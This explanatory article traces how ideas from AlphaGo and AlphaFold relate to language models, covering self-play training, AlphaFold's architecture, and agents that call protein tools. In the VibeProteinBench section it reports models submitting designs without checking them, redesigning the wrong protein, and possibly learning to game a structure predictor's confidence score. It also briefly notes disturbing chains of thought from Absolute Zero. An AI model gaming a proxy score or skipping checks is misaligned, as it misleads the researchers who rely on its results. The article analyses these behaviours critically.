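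Checking answers by running code doesn't seem to be enough to keep self-play from stalling. Absolute Zero has about the most reliable check available, yet Yu and colleagues list it among the methods that often level off quickly. An accurate check keeps the solver from learning wrong answers, but it can't stop the task-setter from writing the same kind of program repeatedly.

Outside data helps with variety, but it isn't strictly necessary either. R-Diverse kept improving without new human questions or code to check the answers. J-Zero, a method from Chu and colleagues, kept improving for longer still. It adds a judge, a network that scores answers, and trains it along with the other two roles so that it can recognise better answers as the solver improves.

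A judge trained on its own scores would only reinforce its existing way of scoring. J-Zero instead trains the judge on pairs of answers in which one is probably better because of how the model produced it. The solver's answer should be better than the task-setter's, since only the solver trains to answer well, and an answer assembled from separately solved parts should be better than one written in a single attempt. These assumptions can't hold every time, but they don't depend on the judge's current scores. J-Zero improved through at least ten rounds, whereas the methods Chu and colleagues compared it with declined after two. It led them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on open-ended ones.

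So the most plausible reading is that self-play in language needs some correction that the two roles can't easily manipulate. In Go, the rules provide this by deciding every game and letting a stronger player exploit a bad habit. In language, human examples, documents, a memory of past questions and an improving judge have each provided some of this correction. None of these experiments has run long enough to show that the improvement would continue. R-Diverse's five rounds total 75 steps of solver training, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

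### How much data is "zero data"?

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and J-Zero all claim to use zero data. The claim is accurate in the sense that nobody supplied a set of questions and answers for the reinforcement learning. But it is wrong as a description of how the models learned to reason, because all three started with models pretrained on enormous amounts of human text, including mathematics and code.

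The starting model also had a large effect on the results. Absolute Zero improved the Qwen code models by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion, but improved Llama 3.1 8B by only 3.2 points. The choice of starting model should matter much less if self-play itself were the source of the skill. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama version occasionally wrote disturbing chains of thought, and they called for work on safety in this kind of training.

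Some of the methods bring in further human data through other models, which AlphaZero did not do. R-Diverse uses a pretrained code model to translate its questions and another network to compare them. J-Zero's judge starts as a ready-made reward model, a type of model trained on collections of preferences about answers.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) come much closer to AlphaZero's starting point. They train two networks from random settings, without any text, images or recordings made outside the experiment. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a tiny programming language. A computer runs the programs to produce strings of bytes, and the other network, the learner, tries to predict each next byte, as a language model predicts the next token.

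Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for strings that would push the learner's parameters along the same line as its recent training. A string that the learner has already mastered hardly moves the parameters, and noise moves them in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward. The highest reward goes to patterns that build on what the learner has recently learned. Rewarding the learner's error, the more obvious choice, would favor random noise most, since nobody can predict it.

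The generator found some recognisable mathematics this way. It wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds, whereas random sampling of programs would have taken more than 53,000 on average. The learner also became able to infer a rule from examples. After seeing enough strings paired with their reversals, it could reverse new strings almost perfectly.

The main result concerns real data that the learner had never seen, including English text, images, music, speech and DNA. Its prediction error, $L$, fell as the computing used for self-play, $C$, increased, following

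$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the error that would remain however much computing the team used, $A$ sets the scale, and $\alpha$ determines how fast the error approaches $E$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times the computing would remove about 21% of the error above $E$. For most kinds of data, $\alpha$ was similar to the values other researchers have found when training directly on that kind of data. Random programs from the same language gave much slower progress, so the generator's choices mattered.

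The similar values of $\alpha$ mean only that the error approaches its floor at a similar rate. The floor is higher for a model that has never seen real data. Self-play with byte strings can teach general patterns that help to predict English, such as repetition and nesting, but it can't teach facts such as the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and don't propose their method as a replacement for natural data. They suggest that it might extend the training of an ordinary model once good data runs out, but they have not yet tested this.

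The models were also very small, with fewer than 25 million parameters each. DeepSeek's base model for R1 is more than 26,000 times as large. On text and code, the learner did worse than one trained on strings from a hand-designed grammar, which are simpler artificial data that also need no human writing. The team also made minor use of real data, choosing settings such as the learning rate partly by testing on English text and DNA. This is still the only experiment here in which "zero data" is nearly true, and its results are the furthest from a useful language model.

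### Self-play in production models

R-Few came from Tencent's AI laboratory, and one of J-Zero's authors works at Google DeepMind, so large companies are studying self-play for language models. This doesn't show that they use it in the models they sell. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 has neither an opponent nor a role that learns to set tasks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's August 2026 accounts of their reinforcement learning neither confirm nor rule out self-play.

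SIMA 2, which learns partly from tasks that Gemini sets, is the nearest documented case at a leading laboratory, but Google DeepMind presented it as a research agent. OpenAI researchers have also trained models in a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which checks them. According to Liu and colleagues, this made the solutions easier to read. Sutskever told Patel that self-play had found a use in such games, but this research doesn't establish that OpenAI trains its products that way.

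Indirect evidence suggests that self-play has had a limited role in language models so far. Brown, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote that language models had seen few successes from it. Liu and colleagues cite press reports that major laboratories were considering budgets of more than $1 billion a year for training environments, and that new companies had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to supply them. Laboratories would have much less reason to buy environments on that scale if their models could already write good ones.

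## AlphaFold's network: what it borrowed and what it passed on

AlphaFold 2 used none of the reinforcement learning, tree search or self-play behind AlphaGo. Anything general models took from it must therefore come from how its network works or how DeepMind trained it. General models share a lot with that network, but most of the shared parts are older than AlphaFold, and some came from language models.

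AlphaFold combines deep learning, attention and designs specific to proteins. Deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of a many-layered network to reduce its errors, is decades old and common to AlphaGo, AlphaFold and every language model. Attention is a way for a network to combine information, and AlphaFold shares it with language models. Only the protein-specific designs are distinctive to AlphaFold. They include a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids, updates that work on triangles of amino acids, and a stage that moves the amino acids around in space.

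### What came from language models

In an attention layer, the network scores how relevant each element of the input is to each of the others. Training determines what counts as relevant. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of what the elements contain. If three elements score 2, 1 and 0, the standard conversion gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the network compares every pair of elements, two amino acids at opposite ends of a chain can influence each other within a single layer, as can two words at opposite ends of a paragraph.

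Researchers developed attention for machine translation in 2014. In 2017 a team at Google built a translation network, the transformer, almost entirely from attention and simple layers, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Jumper and colleagues wrote that the success of attention in language, and later in computer vision, had inspired people to try it on protein sequences. Researchers had also borrowed from computer vision for earlier folding programs. They treated the table of which positions mutate together and the table of distances between amino acids as images, and trained a network to turn the first into the second.

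AlphaFold 2 also took a training task from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in hidden words. DeepMind hid or changed random amino acids in the related sequences and trained AlphaFold to restore them while it learned to predict structures. Knowing which positions mutate together makes it easier to fill the gaps, so the network could learn those relationships without anyone choosing a statistic to measure them. Most general models learn to predict the next token instead, so AlphaFold's task is closer to that of an older kind of language model.

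### The Evoformer and its triangles

The main part of AlphaFold 2 is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks. Each block has its own parameters, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. The Evoformer works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review of techniques that structural biology shares with other fields, describes this pair table as a generalisation of the contact map, an older kind of table showing which amino acids are close together. Each entry in the pair table is a list of numbers, which can describe the relationship between two positions in more detail.

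Each block updates the tables in three ways:

1. It applies attention along the rows and columns of the sequence table, using the pair table to help decide which positions matter to each other.
2. For every pair of positions, it multiplies their features together in each related sequence and adds the results to the pair table. Positions that tend to change together leave a trace there.
3. It updates each entry of the pair table using the other two sides of every triangle that the pair belongs to.

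The triangles matter because distances have to be consistent. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 7 ångströms apart, then A and C must be between 2 and 12 ångströms apart. If the table implies 20 ångströms for A and C, at least one of the three entries is wrong. AlphaFold's network doesn't enforce this constraint, but the triangle updates let the entries for A–B and B–C change the entry for A–C, which makes the constraint easier to learn.

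There are two kinds of triangle update. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, write the cheaper one, triangle multiplication, in simplified form as

$$\text{update to } z_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{L} (W_a z_{ik}) \odot (W_b z_{jk})$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the table's entry for positions $i$ and $j$, $W_a$ and $W_b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists item by item. The sum runs over every possible third position $k$ in a protein of length $L$. For 300 amino acids, that is 27 million combinations in each update, and doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The other kind, triangle attention, uses attention to weight the third positions by importance, and takes more computation. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone could produce accurate structures, but using both was better.

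Triangle updates are the clearest example of an AlphaFold feature that ordinary language models lack. A transformer compares pairs of tokens in each attention layer, but it keeps no table of pairs to refine from one layer to the next. *Trion-1* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on adapting a language model to proteins, also notes that language models lack explicit modules for such interactions.

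### From pairs to coordinates

The structure module turns the two tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle of three atoms that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. In each of eight rounds, an attention layer that takes account of positions in space determines how each triangle should move and turn. All eight rounds use the same parameters.

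DeepMind designed this layer so that rotating the whole protein rotates the predicted structure and changes nothing else. The network therefore doesn't have to learn separately that rotation leaves a protein's shape unchanged. The module can also break the chain temporarily, which lets it correct one region without moving everything attached to it. At the end, a physics program repairs the remaining faults in the bonds, though this doesn't improve the main accuracy scores.

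Text has no orientation in space, so a language model has no obvious use for this module. DeepMind replaced it in the next version of AlphaFold.

### Recycling and looped networks

AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back in as input, which DeepMind calls recycling. Jumper and colleagues ran proteins through the network's 48 blocks four times and extracted 192 intermediate structures for each to see how the prediction developed. The prediction for one protein reached its final shape within the first few blocks, but the prediction for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, changed shape several times and needed nearly the full depth. *SeedFold* (2025), a paper on larger folding models, treats recycling as a way to approximate a deeper network without adding parameters.

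Some recent reasoning networks work in a similar way. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network of two layers and about 7 million parameters that starts with a guess at a puzzle's answer and repeatedly improves it. The network also keeps a separate set of working numbers, which it updates six times before each revision of the answer. It revises the answer three times in each of up to 16 improvement steps. A version trained on 1,000 difficult sudoku puzzles solved 87.4% of new ones, while an ordinary network of 27 million parameters that directly predicted the answer solved none.

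The reference list of *Less is More* contains no AlphaFold paper, although its method looks a lot like recycling. Jolicoeur-Martineau presents the method as a simplification of an earlier recursive network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. *Looped Actor* (2026) identifies the Universal Transformer of 2018 as the first looped transformer, meaning one that applies the same layers repeatedly. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) cites the same design and another from 2020. The Universal Transformer came out before AlphaFold 2, and Jumper and colleagues related recycling to work in computer vision. Some researchers may still have had AlphaFold in mind, but the citations suggest that looped transformers developed separately from it.

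Some language models now use looping, though on a modest scale. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that performed competitively with ordinary models with tens of billions. It also describes Ouro, a family of looped models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. These are general language models, unlike the puzzle network, whose best sudoku version solved none of the mazes. But they are far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which can revise its work in its chain of thought without looped layers.

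### Learning from its own predictions

AlphaFold 2's self-distillation, in which a new network learned partly from an earlier one's predictions, followed noisy student, a method from image recognition. DeepMind added noise by cropping the proteins and removing some of the related sequences. The new network then had to reach the same answer with less information, which kept it from simply copying the earlier one. Three quarters of its training examples came from the predicted structures and one quarter from experimental ones.

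General models also learn from text that models have written, as DeepSeek's R1 did. DeepSeek could filter its examples by comparing solutions with known answers, whereas DeepMind had no experimental structures for the new proteins and relied on the network's own confidence to filter them. Distillation is older than both systems, so its use in a language model isn't evidence that the technique came from AlphaFold.

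### AlphaFold 3 and diffusion

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drug molecules and other chemicals. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler network in which only four blocks process the related sequences. The Pairformer, which replaced the Evoformer, has 48 blocks that keep the pair table and its triangle updates but drop the sequence table.

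Diffusion, a method best known from image generators, replaced the structure module. In training, the developers add random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to predict the true positions from the noisy ones. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise in many small steps, as image generators do with pixels. Heavy noise hides everything but the overall shape, so the network has to learn that first, while light noise forces it to learn details such as the lengths of chemical bonds.

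Diffusion let DeepMind drop AlphaFold 2's special treatment of rotation. The team had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module only modestly affected accuracy, and representing every molecule as if it were a chain of amino acids would have been awkward. AlphaFold 3 therefore works directly on atom positions and is trained on molecules in random orientations.

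DeepMind took diffusion from work on image generation, along with its tendency to invent plausible detail. Like language models, AlphaFold 3 tended to hallucinate, producing neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this through distillation. They added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version to the training data, because those predictions showed such parts as long, loose loops.

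### Folding without triangles

If a standard transformer could fold proteins as well as AlphaFold does, the protein-specific designs would look more like an aid to learning than a requirement. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, tested this at Apple with a network that has no pair table, triangle updates or set of related sequences. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. If $x$ is an atom's true position and $\epsilon$ is a random starting point, training places the atom somewhere between them:

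$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $x - \epsilon$ that would carry the atom from its starting point to its true position as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Along one axis, an atom that starts at 2 and belongs at 10 would be at 4 when $t$ is 0.25. The correct velocity is 8, which carries it the remaining 6 units by the time $t$ reaches 1.

The largest SimpleFold has 3 billion parameters. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shapes match, where 1 is a perfect match. The first test has 183 proteins, and the second has 70 from CASP14, the contest that AlphaFold 2 won.

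| Model | Looks up related sequences | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but was well behind on the harder one, CASP14. Its lack of triangle operations may not be the main reason, because ESMFold has them and did no better on CASP14. Neither model uses the related sequences that AlphaFold 2 takes as input. SimpleFold was better than AlphaFold 2 at producing the range of shapes that a flexible protein takes. The variation in its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the movement in protein simulations, against 0.10 for AlphaFold 2.

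AlphaFold's designs still influenced SimpleFold through its training data. Only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures came from experiments. The rest were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both have triangle updates. So SimpleFold shows that a standard transformer can learn much of what those networks learned when it trains mostly on their predictions. Learning the same from experimental structures alone would be a stronger result. SimpleFold also builds in some knowledge of proteins, since it groups atoms by amino acid and its training penalizes errors in the distances between nearby atoms.

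Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues, at the drug-discovery company Genesis Research and the University of Texas at Austin, came closer to isolating the effect of the triangle operations. They modified Boltz-1, an open model descended from AlphaFold 3, and trained versions with different networks on the same data. Removing triangle attention but keeping triangle multiplication did not reduce accuracy, and it cut the computation needed for training by 34%. Accuracy fell when they also removed the pair updates from the main network, leaving a transformer that worked only on the sequence. The version with triangle multiplication predicted local distances better than this transformer in 93.7% of test cases and overall shape better in 74.7%. On complexes of antibodies and their targets, it succeeded 23% of the time and the transformer 8%.

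That is evidence that some of AlphaFold's geometry is needed, but it doesn't refute SimpleFold. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of molecules instead of single proteins, used far less predicted data than SimpleFold did, and did not give the transformer a protein language model to start from. On RNA, where training data is scarce, their plain transformer did slightly better, although that test had only 27 structures.

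Work in 2026 has not settled the matter. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) found that networks with a pair table process biochemistry first and geometry later, but left open whether SimpleFold does something equivalent. *SimpleDesign* (2026), on inventing new proteins, reports that an ordinary transformer was highly competitive with a more specialised arrangement of transformers. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) presents faster code for triangle operations. In tests at the sizes used to train OpenFold3, an open folding model, the code roughly halved the time for a triangle multiplication at the smallest size, which is useful only because folding models still rely on that operation.

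### Protein language models

SimpleFold starts from ESM-2, a protein language model from a series that began at Meta. ESM-2 learned to fill in hidden amino acids in a large collection of protein sequences, as BERT did with words. AlphaFold 2 looks up a protein's relatives for each prediction, whereas ESM-2 stores patterns learned from many protein families in its parameters. ESMFold adds a folding network to ESM-2. Wang and colleagues note that this approach tends to work better than AlphaFold's for proteins with few known relatives. The CASP14 scores show how much the lookup helps in other cases.

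ESM-2 and ESMFold use a method that came from language models, but they are still specialists that can't hold a conversation or write a program. *Trion-1* describes an attempt to put folding into a model that can also use ordinary language. The team began with Qwen3-4B, a general model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and added new tokens for amino acids and for small pieces of protein backbone. Folding then becomes a kind of translation from amino-acid tokens to backbone tokens.

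Trion-1 is a diffusion language model, so it starts with all the answer's tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right as most language models do. This approach should suit proteins, because an amino acid may touch another that comes much later in the chain. The team compared a version that works on the whole answer at once with one that works through it in blocks of 32 tokens. It also tested BioMatrix, another group's model, which writes from left to right. The table gives average TM-scores for a single attempt, using a standard alignment of the backbones.

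| Model | Built on a general language model | CAMEO 2022 | 449 structures selected by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | No | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| SimpleFold | No | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ESM3 | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Trion-1, whole answer at once | Yes | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Trion-1, in blocks | Yes | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| BioMatrix | Yes | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The paper's headline scores for Trion-1, 0.81 and 0.86, use a different calculation, which also raises ESMFold's scores to 0.91 and 0.94. On either measure, a modified language model can now predict structures fairly well without triangle updates, but is clearly behind specialist models. The comparison is also an independent test of SimpleFold, which did about as well as ESMFold.

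Trion-1 still relied on DPLM-2, a model built for proteins, for the tokens that represent pieces of backbone and the program that turns them back into coordinates. The version that folded best was also worse at language tasks. It correctly answered 56.1% of a set of questions about protein sequences, compared with 62.2% for the version that worked in blocks. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, scored 62.4% on the same questions. The team did not report folding scores for Claude, GPT or Gemini, so these results don't show how well the leading general models would fold a protein unaided.

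### Built-in knowledge and predicted confidence

Even if most of AlphaFold's parts came from elsewhere, it might have contributed a method of building human knowledge of a problem into the network and having the network estimate how accurate its own answer is.

Within protein science, there is a good case for built-in knowledge. Jumper and colleagues argued that it let AlphaFold 2 learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known structures. They also tested the system by removing its parts one at a time. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, describes the result as many mechanisms whose separate contributions largely add up to the whole. The antibody results from Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues also support built-in knowledge.

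But the idea was already common. Image-recognition networks had long been designed on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, and AlphaGo Zero relied on the symmetry of the Go board. DeepMind later removed such built-in knowledge as the range of problems grew. It dropped the board symmetry in AlphaZero, which also had to play chess, and dropped AlphaFold's special treatment of rotation in AlphaFold 3, which extended to other molecules. A general model covers a much wider range, so its developers can safely assume less about every task, and it has so much text to learn from that such assumptions would help it less. The Trion-1 team similarly plans to improve folding by training the model on its own output rather than adding triangle modules to a simple language-model design.

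Predicted confidence looks more useful for general models. AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the distances to its neighbours are. Across 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. SimpleFold has a similar output, with a correlation of 0.77.

Some recursive reasoning networks also estimate whether their own answers are correct. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network learns to do this for its current answer, and the training program uses the estimate to determine when to move on to another puzzle. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes using such an estimate to pick the best of several candidate answers, as DeepMind did with the predictions of its five AlphaFold networks. However, the paper credits the related practice of stopping early to work by Graves in 2017 and Banino and colleagues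 in 2021, so this is another similarity to AlphaFold that isn't documented as coming from it.

It would also be harder to train a general model to predict its own errors. AlphaFold could learn to do this because DeepMind had an experimental structure to compare with each prediction. A language model's token probabilities are no substitute, because a likely next word can still belong to a wrong answer. Developers could train a separate error estimate, but only where they can check the answers, as in mathematics and code.

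AlphaFold's confidence scores have been adopted more widely than the method behind them. Wang and colleagues used them to decide which predicted structures were good enough to train SimpleFold. The Trion-1 team used one of these scores, pLDDT, to grade new proteins that language models had designed from written descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7's designs averaged 71.3 and those from the block version of Trion-1 averaged 70.7. Researchers have thus used a measure introduced with AlphaFold to judge a general model's work on proteins, although that model contains no part of AlphaFold's network.

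## Specialist systems used as tools by general ones

A general model can use AlphaFold as a separate program, without containing any part of it. Developers give the model a description of the tools it can use. To get a protein's structure, the model writes a request that names AlphaFold and includes an amino-acid sequence. Software around the model detects the request, runs AlphaFold and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues its response. This process doesn't change the parameters of either network.

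The general model receives only a small part of what AlphaFold computes. It may get a file of atom positions and some confidence scores, but not the pair table in which AlphaFold's network represents how the amino acids relate to each other. If the two were one network, the general model could use that table in its own reasoning.

### From a request to a revised design

*The Virtual Lab* describes a Stanford project in which language-model agents designed nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, to bind recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent acted as the lead scientist and others as a chemist, a computer scientist and a critic. They discussed the work in meetings, and a human researcher gave occasional high-level feedback. A set of notes on the project, *Virtual Lab of AI agents*, lists the tools in the order the agents arranged them:

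1. The researcher asks for nanobodies that bind a variant called KP.3. The agents decide to alter four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones, and write code to run the tools.
2. ESM, a protein language model, scores possible changes by comparing the probability of the new amino acid with that of the original. If these are 0.2 and 0.1, the score is $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$, and a positive score means that the change looks plausible.
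3. The best candidates go to AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for proteins that attach to each other. It takes the sequences of the nanobody and the viral protein, predicts their joint structure, and gives a confidence score for the region where they meet.
4. Rosetta, a modelling package based on physics, estimates how strongly the two would bind.
5. The code combines the three scores into a weighted total, and the best designs return to step 2 for further changes.

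Suppose ESM scores a change as plausible, but AlphaFold's confidence score for the contact region falls from 80 to 60. Although AlphaFold doesn't propose any part of the design, its lower score reduces the total, so the next round will probably build on a different change.

The language model made its main decisions early, when the agents chose the tools and wrote the code. The code could then run the loop without a language model deciding on each AlphaFold call. A review of the preprint on PREreview praises the design for letting a user swap any of the three tools for another.

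The researchers made and tested 92 of the designs. More than 90% bound the original form of the virus and two (about 2%) showed promise against newer variants, according to IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*, a secondary account. The agents had started from nanobodies already known to bind earlier forms of the virus, which makes the first figure less impressive. The newer variants were the actual target. Two promising designs could still be useful, since a laboratory needs only one good nanobody to develop further. But the results don't show how much AlphaFold contributed, because all 92 designs had gone through the same three tools.

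### Google's tools for scientists

In May 2026 Google launched Science Skills, a bundle that links AI agents to more than 30 life science databases and tools. Google's *Gemini for Science* lists the AlphaFold Database among them and says that researchers can use the bundle in Antigravity, Google's platform for agents. The database holds structures that AlphaFold has already predicted for known proteins. Looking up a structure is quicker than running AlphaFold, but a newly designed protein won't be in the database.

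In a newer example, *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Antigravity platform as a workbench where agents find new antimicrobial peptides (short protein chains that kill microbes), evaluate their structures and rank them within hours.

Google's evidence for these tools is mostly about speed. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports an internal Google test in which an analysis of protein structures took minutes instead of hours and suggested how mutations in the AK2 gene might cause disease. A fair test would give the same model the same problems with and without the tools.

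### The same models with and without tools

In *VibeProteinBench*, Seo, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five general models, using three kinds of task. In recognition, the model answers questions about a protein from its sequence, such as which amino acids lie buried inside. In engineering, it has to improve a property such as solubility by changing marked positions but not protected ones. In generation, it writes a new protein to perform a described function or bind a given target. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

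The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, first without tools and then with them.

| Model | Recognition | Engineering | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.6 → 84.7 | 56.7 → 60.0 | 7.6 → 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0 → 82.3 | 38.3 → 45.0 | 14.8 → 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.8 → 84.8 | 40.0 → 55.0 | 11.4 → 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.7 → 74.0 | 40.0 → 56.7 | 5.7 → 12.4 |
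| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.1 → 76.2 | 45.0 → 65.0 | 5.7 → 6.2 |

Tools raised all 15 scores, which is unlikely to be luck, although some of the gains are tiny. On the 60 engineering problems, GPT-5.4 got only two more right with tools. The average score on generation rose from about 9% to 15%, and even the best model with tools failed more than three-quarters of the time. Designing new proteins is hard for specialist systems too. BoltzGen, which is built to design proteins that bind a target, beat the language models on that type of problem but passed only 36.7% of the time.

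Much of the trouble came from how the models used the tools. According to labels assigned by another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model submitted a sequence without any check of its structure in 55.4% of the runs. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to design a small protein that would bind a particular target. It predicted the structure of its design alone and submitted it after getting a good confidence score of 86.2, which didn't show whether the protein would bind to the target. In 12.9% of the runs, the model redesigned the target instead of the protein meant to bind it.

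Tools can also distract a model. When Seo and colleagues stopped telling the models which positions to change, DeepSeek-V3.2's typical number of tool calls rose from 5 to 14, and it gave no answer to 24 of the 60 problems, up from 8.

Seo and colleagues checked the designs only by computer. Their main check on structure was the confidence score of Protenix, an open system modelled on AlphaFold 3. A model that can run a similar predictor may learn which designs get high scores, and some of those may not work in a laboratory. So the higher scores show that tools help models produce designs that other software rates highly. The tools probably also help models design better proteins, but the scores are weaker evidence of that.

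Developers can prevent some of the mistakes by making a tool easier to use. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) reports that a language model could not handle Rosetta's complicated scripting language with better instructions alone, so the researchers built an environment that reduced the scripts to a set of meaningful actions. With this environment, the agent matched leading specialist networks at designing sequences for a fixed protein shape. Its designs were also better than human experts' when the task called for amino acids outside the standard 20, for which there is too little data to train a specialist network.

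### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for finding better algorithms, reverses the usual arrangement. A fixed procedure is in charge and calls a general model for ideas:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and gives it a score.
2. The procedure puts some of the better versions so far into a prompt and has a Gemini model suggest changes.
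3. The evaluator runs each changed version and scores it.
4. Good versions go into a store from which later prompts draw. The store keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

Hassabis credits AlphaEvolve with a "Move 37 moment" for finding a new way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The ordinary method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4-by-4 matrices split into four 2-by-2 blocks. Using it once to combine the blocks and again to multiply them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part.

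Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the formulas, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Google. Its practical value is modest. Larger grids can be split into blocks repeatedly, and each fourfold increase in size then takes 48 times as many multiplications instead of 49. For two grids of 1,024 by 1,024, the saving is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{48}{49}\right)^5 \approx 10\%$$

compared with Strassen's method. That count leaves out additions and the time a computer spends moving data, so the new method isn't necessarily faster. Other researchers also soon found a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

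ERA, a related Google system that also writes and scores programs, is closer to AlphaGo because it builds a similar tree search around a general model. According to Google's 2025 preprint, each point in the tree is a complete program, and each branch is a language model's rewrite of it. ERA uses a rule inspired by AlphaZero's to choose which program to rewrite next. It avoids the difficulty of judging half-finished work because every program in the tree can be run and scored.

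Tech Times reports that ERA produced 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a system that tries thousands of programs may find some that fit the test data by chance, so forecasts published before the outcomes were known would be more convincing.

### The AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist looks for scientific hypotheses, which no program can run and score. Several language-model agents generate hypotheses, debate them and compare them in what Tech Times calls an "idea tournament", scoring each one for novelty and feasibility. According to Google's first description of the system, from 2025, it ranks the hypotheses with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A hypothesis rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons. Unlike chess ratings, which are based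 on the results of games, these ratings are based on language models' opinions. If the models all favor ideas that merely sound good, more debate won't correct that bias.

Hassabis says that DeepMind is integrating AlphaGo's "search and reasoning principles" into the co-scientist, and the only mechanism he mentions is debate. Google has called these debates a form of self-play. They resemble self-play in that copies of a model argue against each other, but the model's parameters don't change, so it is no better at science afterward.

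| Ingredient of AlphaGo | AlphaEvolve | AI co-scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Network that proposes options | Yes, a language model | Yes, a language model |
| Comparing many options before choosing | Yes | Yes |
| Exact measure of success | Yes, from running the program | No, language models judge |
| Tree search with visit counts | No | No |
| Value network for unfinished work | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning from the results | No | No |

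Both systems therefore adapt AlphaGo's general idea of proposing options and evaluating them. AlphaEvolve also has something like a game's clear result, which helps explain why its discoveries are easier to confirm.

Researchers have to confirm the co-scientist's suggestions in a laboratory. Tech Times reports that a Stanford team used the system to identify vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, as a possible treatment for liver fibrosis (scarring). They tested it on small pieces of laboratory-grown liver tissue. A signalling protein involved in scarring alters how cells package their DNA, and vorinostat reduced those alterations by 91%. The experiment measured only one process connected with scarring, in tissue samples rather than patients. Many drugs that do well at this stage fail later.

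Hassabis writes that in another case, at Imperial College London, the system independently reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing. Matching an existing hypothesis is a weaker test than making a new prediction, because the decades of literature the system analysed may have contained much of the answer.

### Separate parts or one network

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, favours hybrids that combine networks with explicit rules, symbols and search. He regards systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold as evidence for this view, since their designers built in structure that the networks did not have to learn. In the Machine Learning Street Talk episode *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), the podcast's presenter, Tim Scarfe, similarly calls AlphaFold a proof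 that hybrid models work, and he expects many scientific models to be customised like it.

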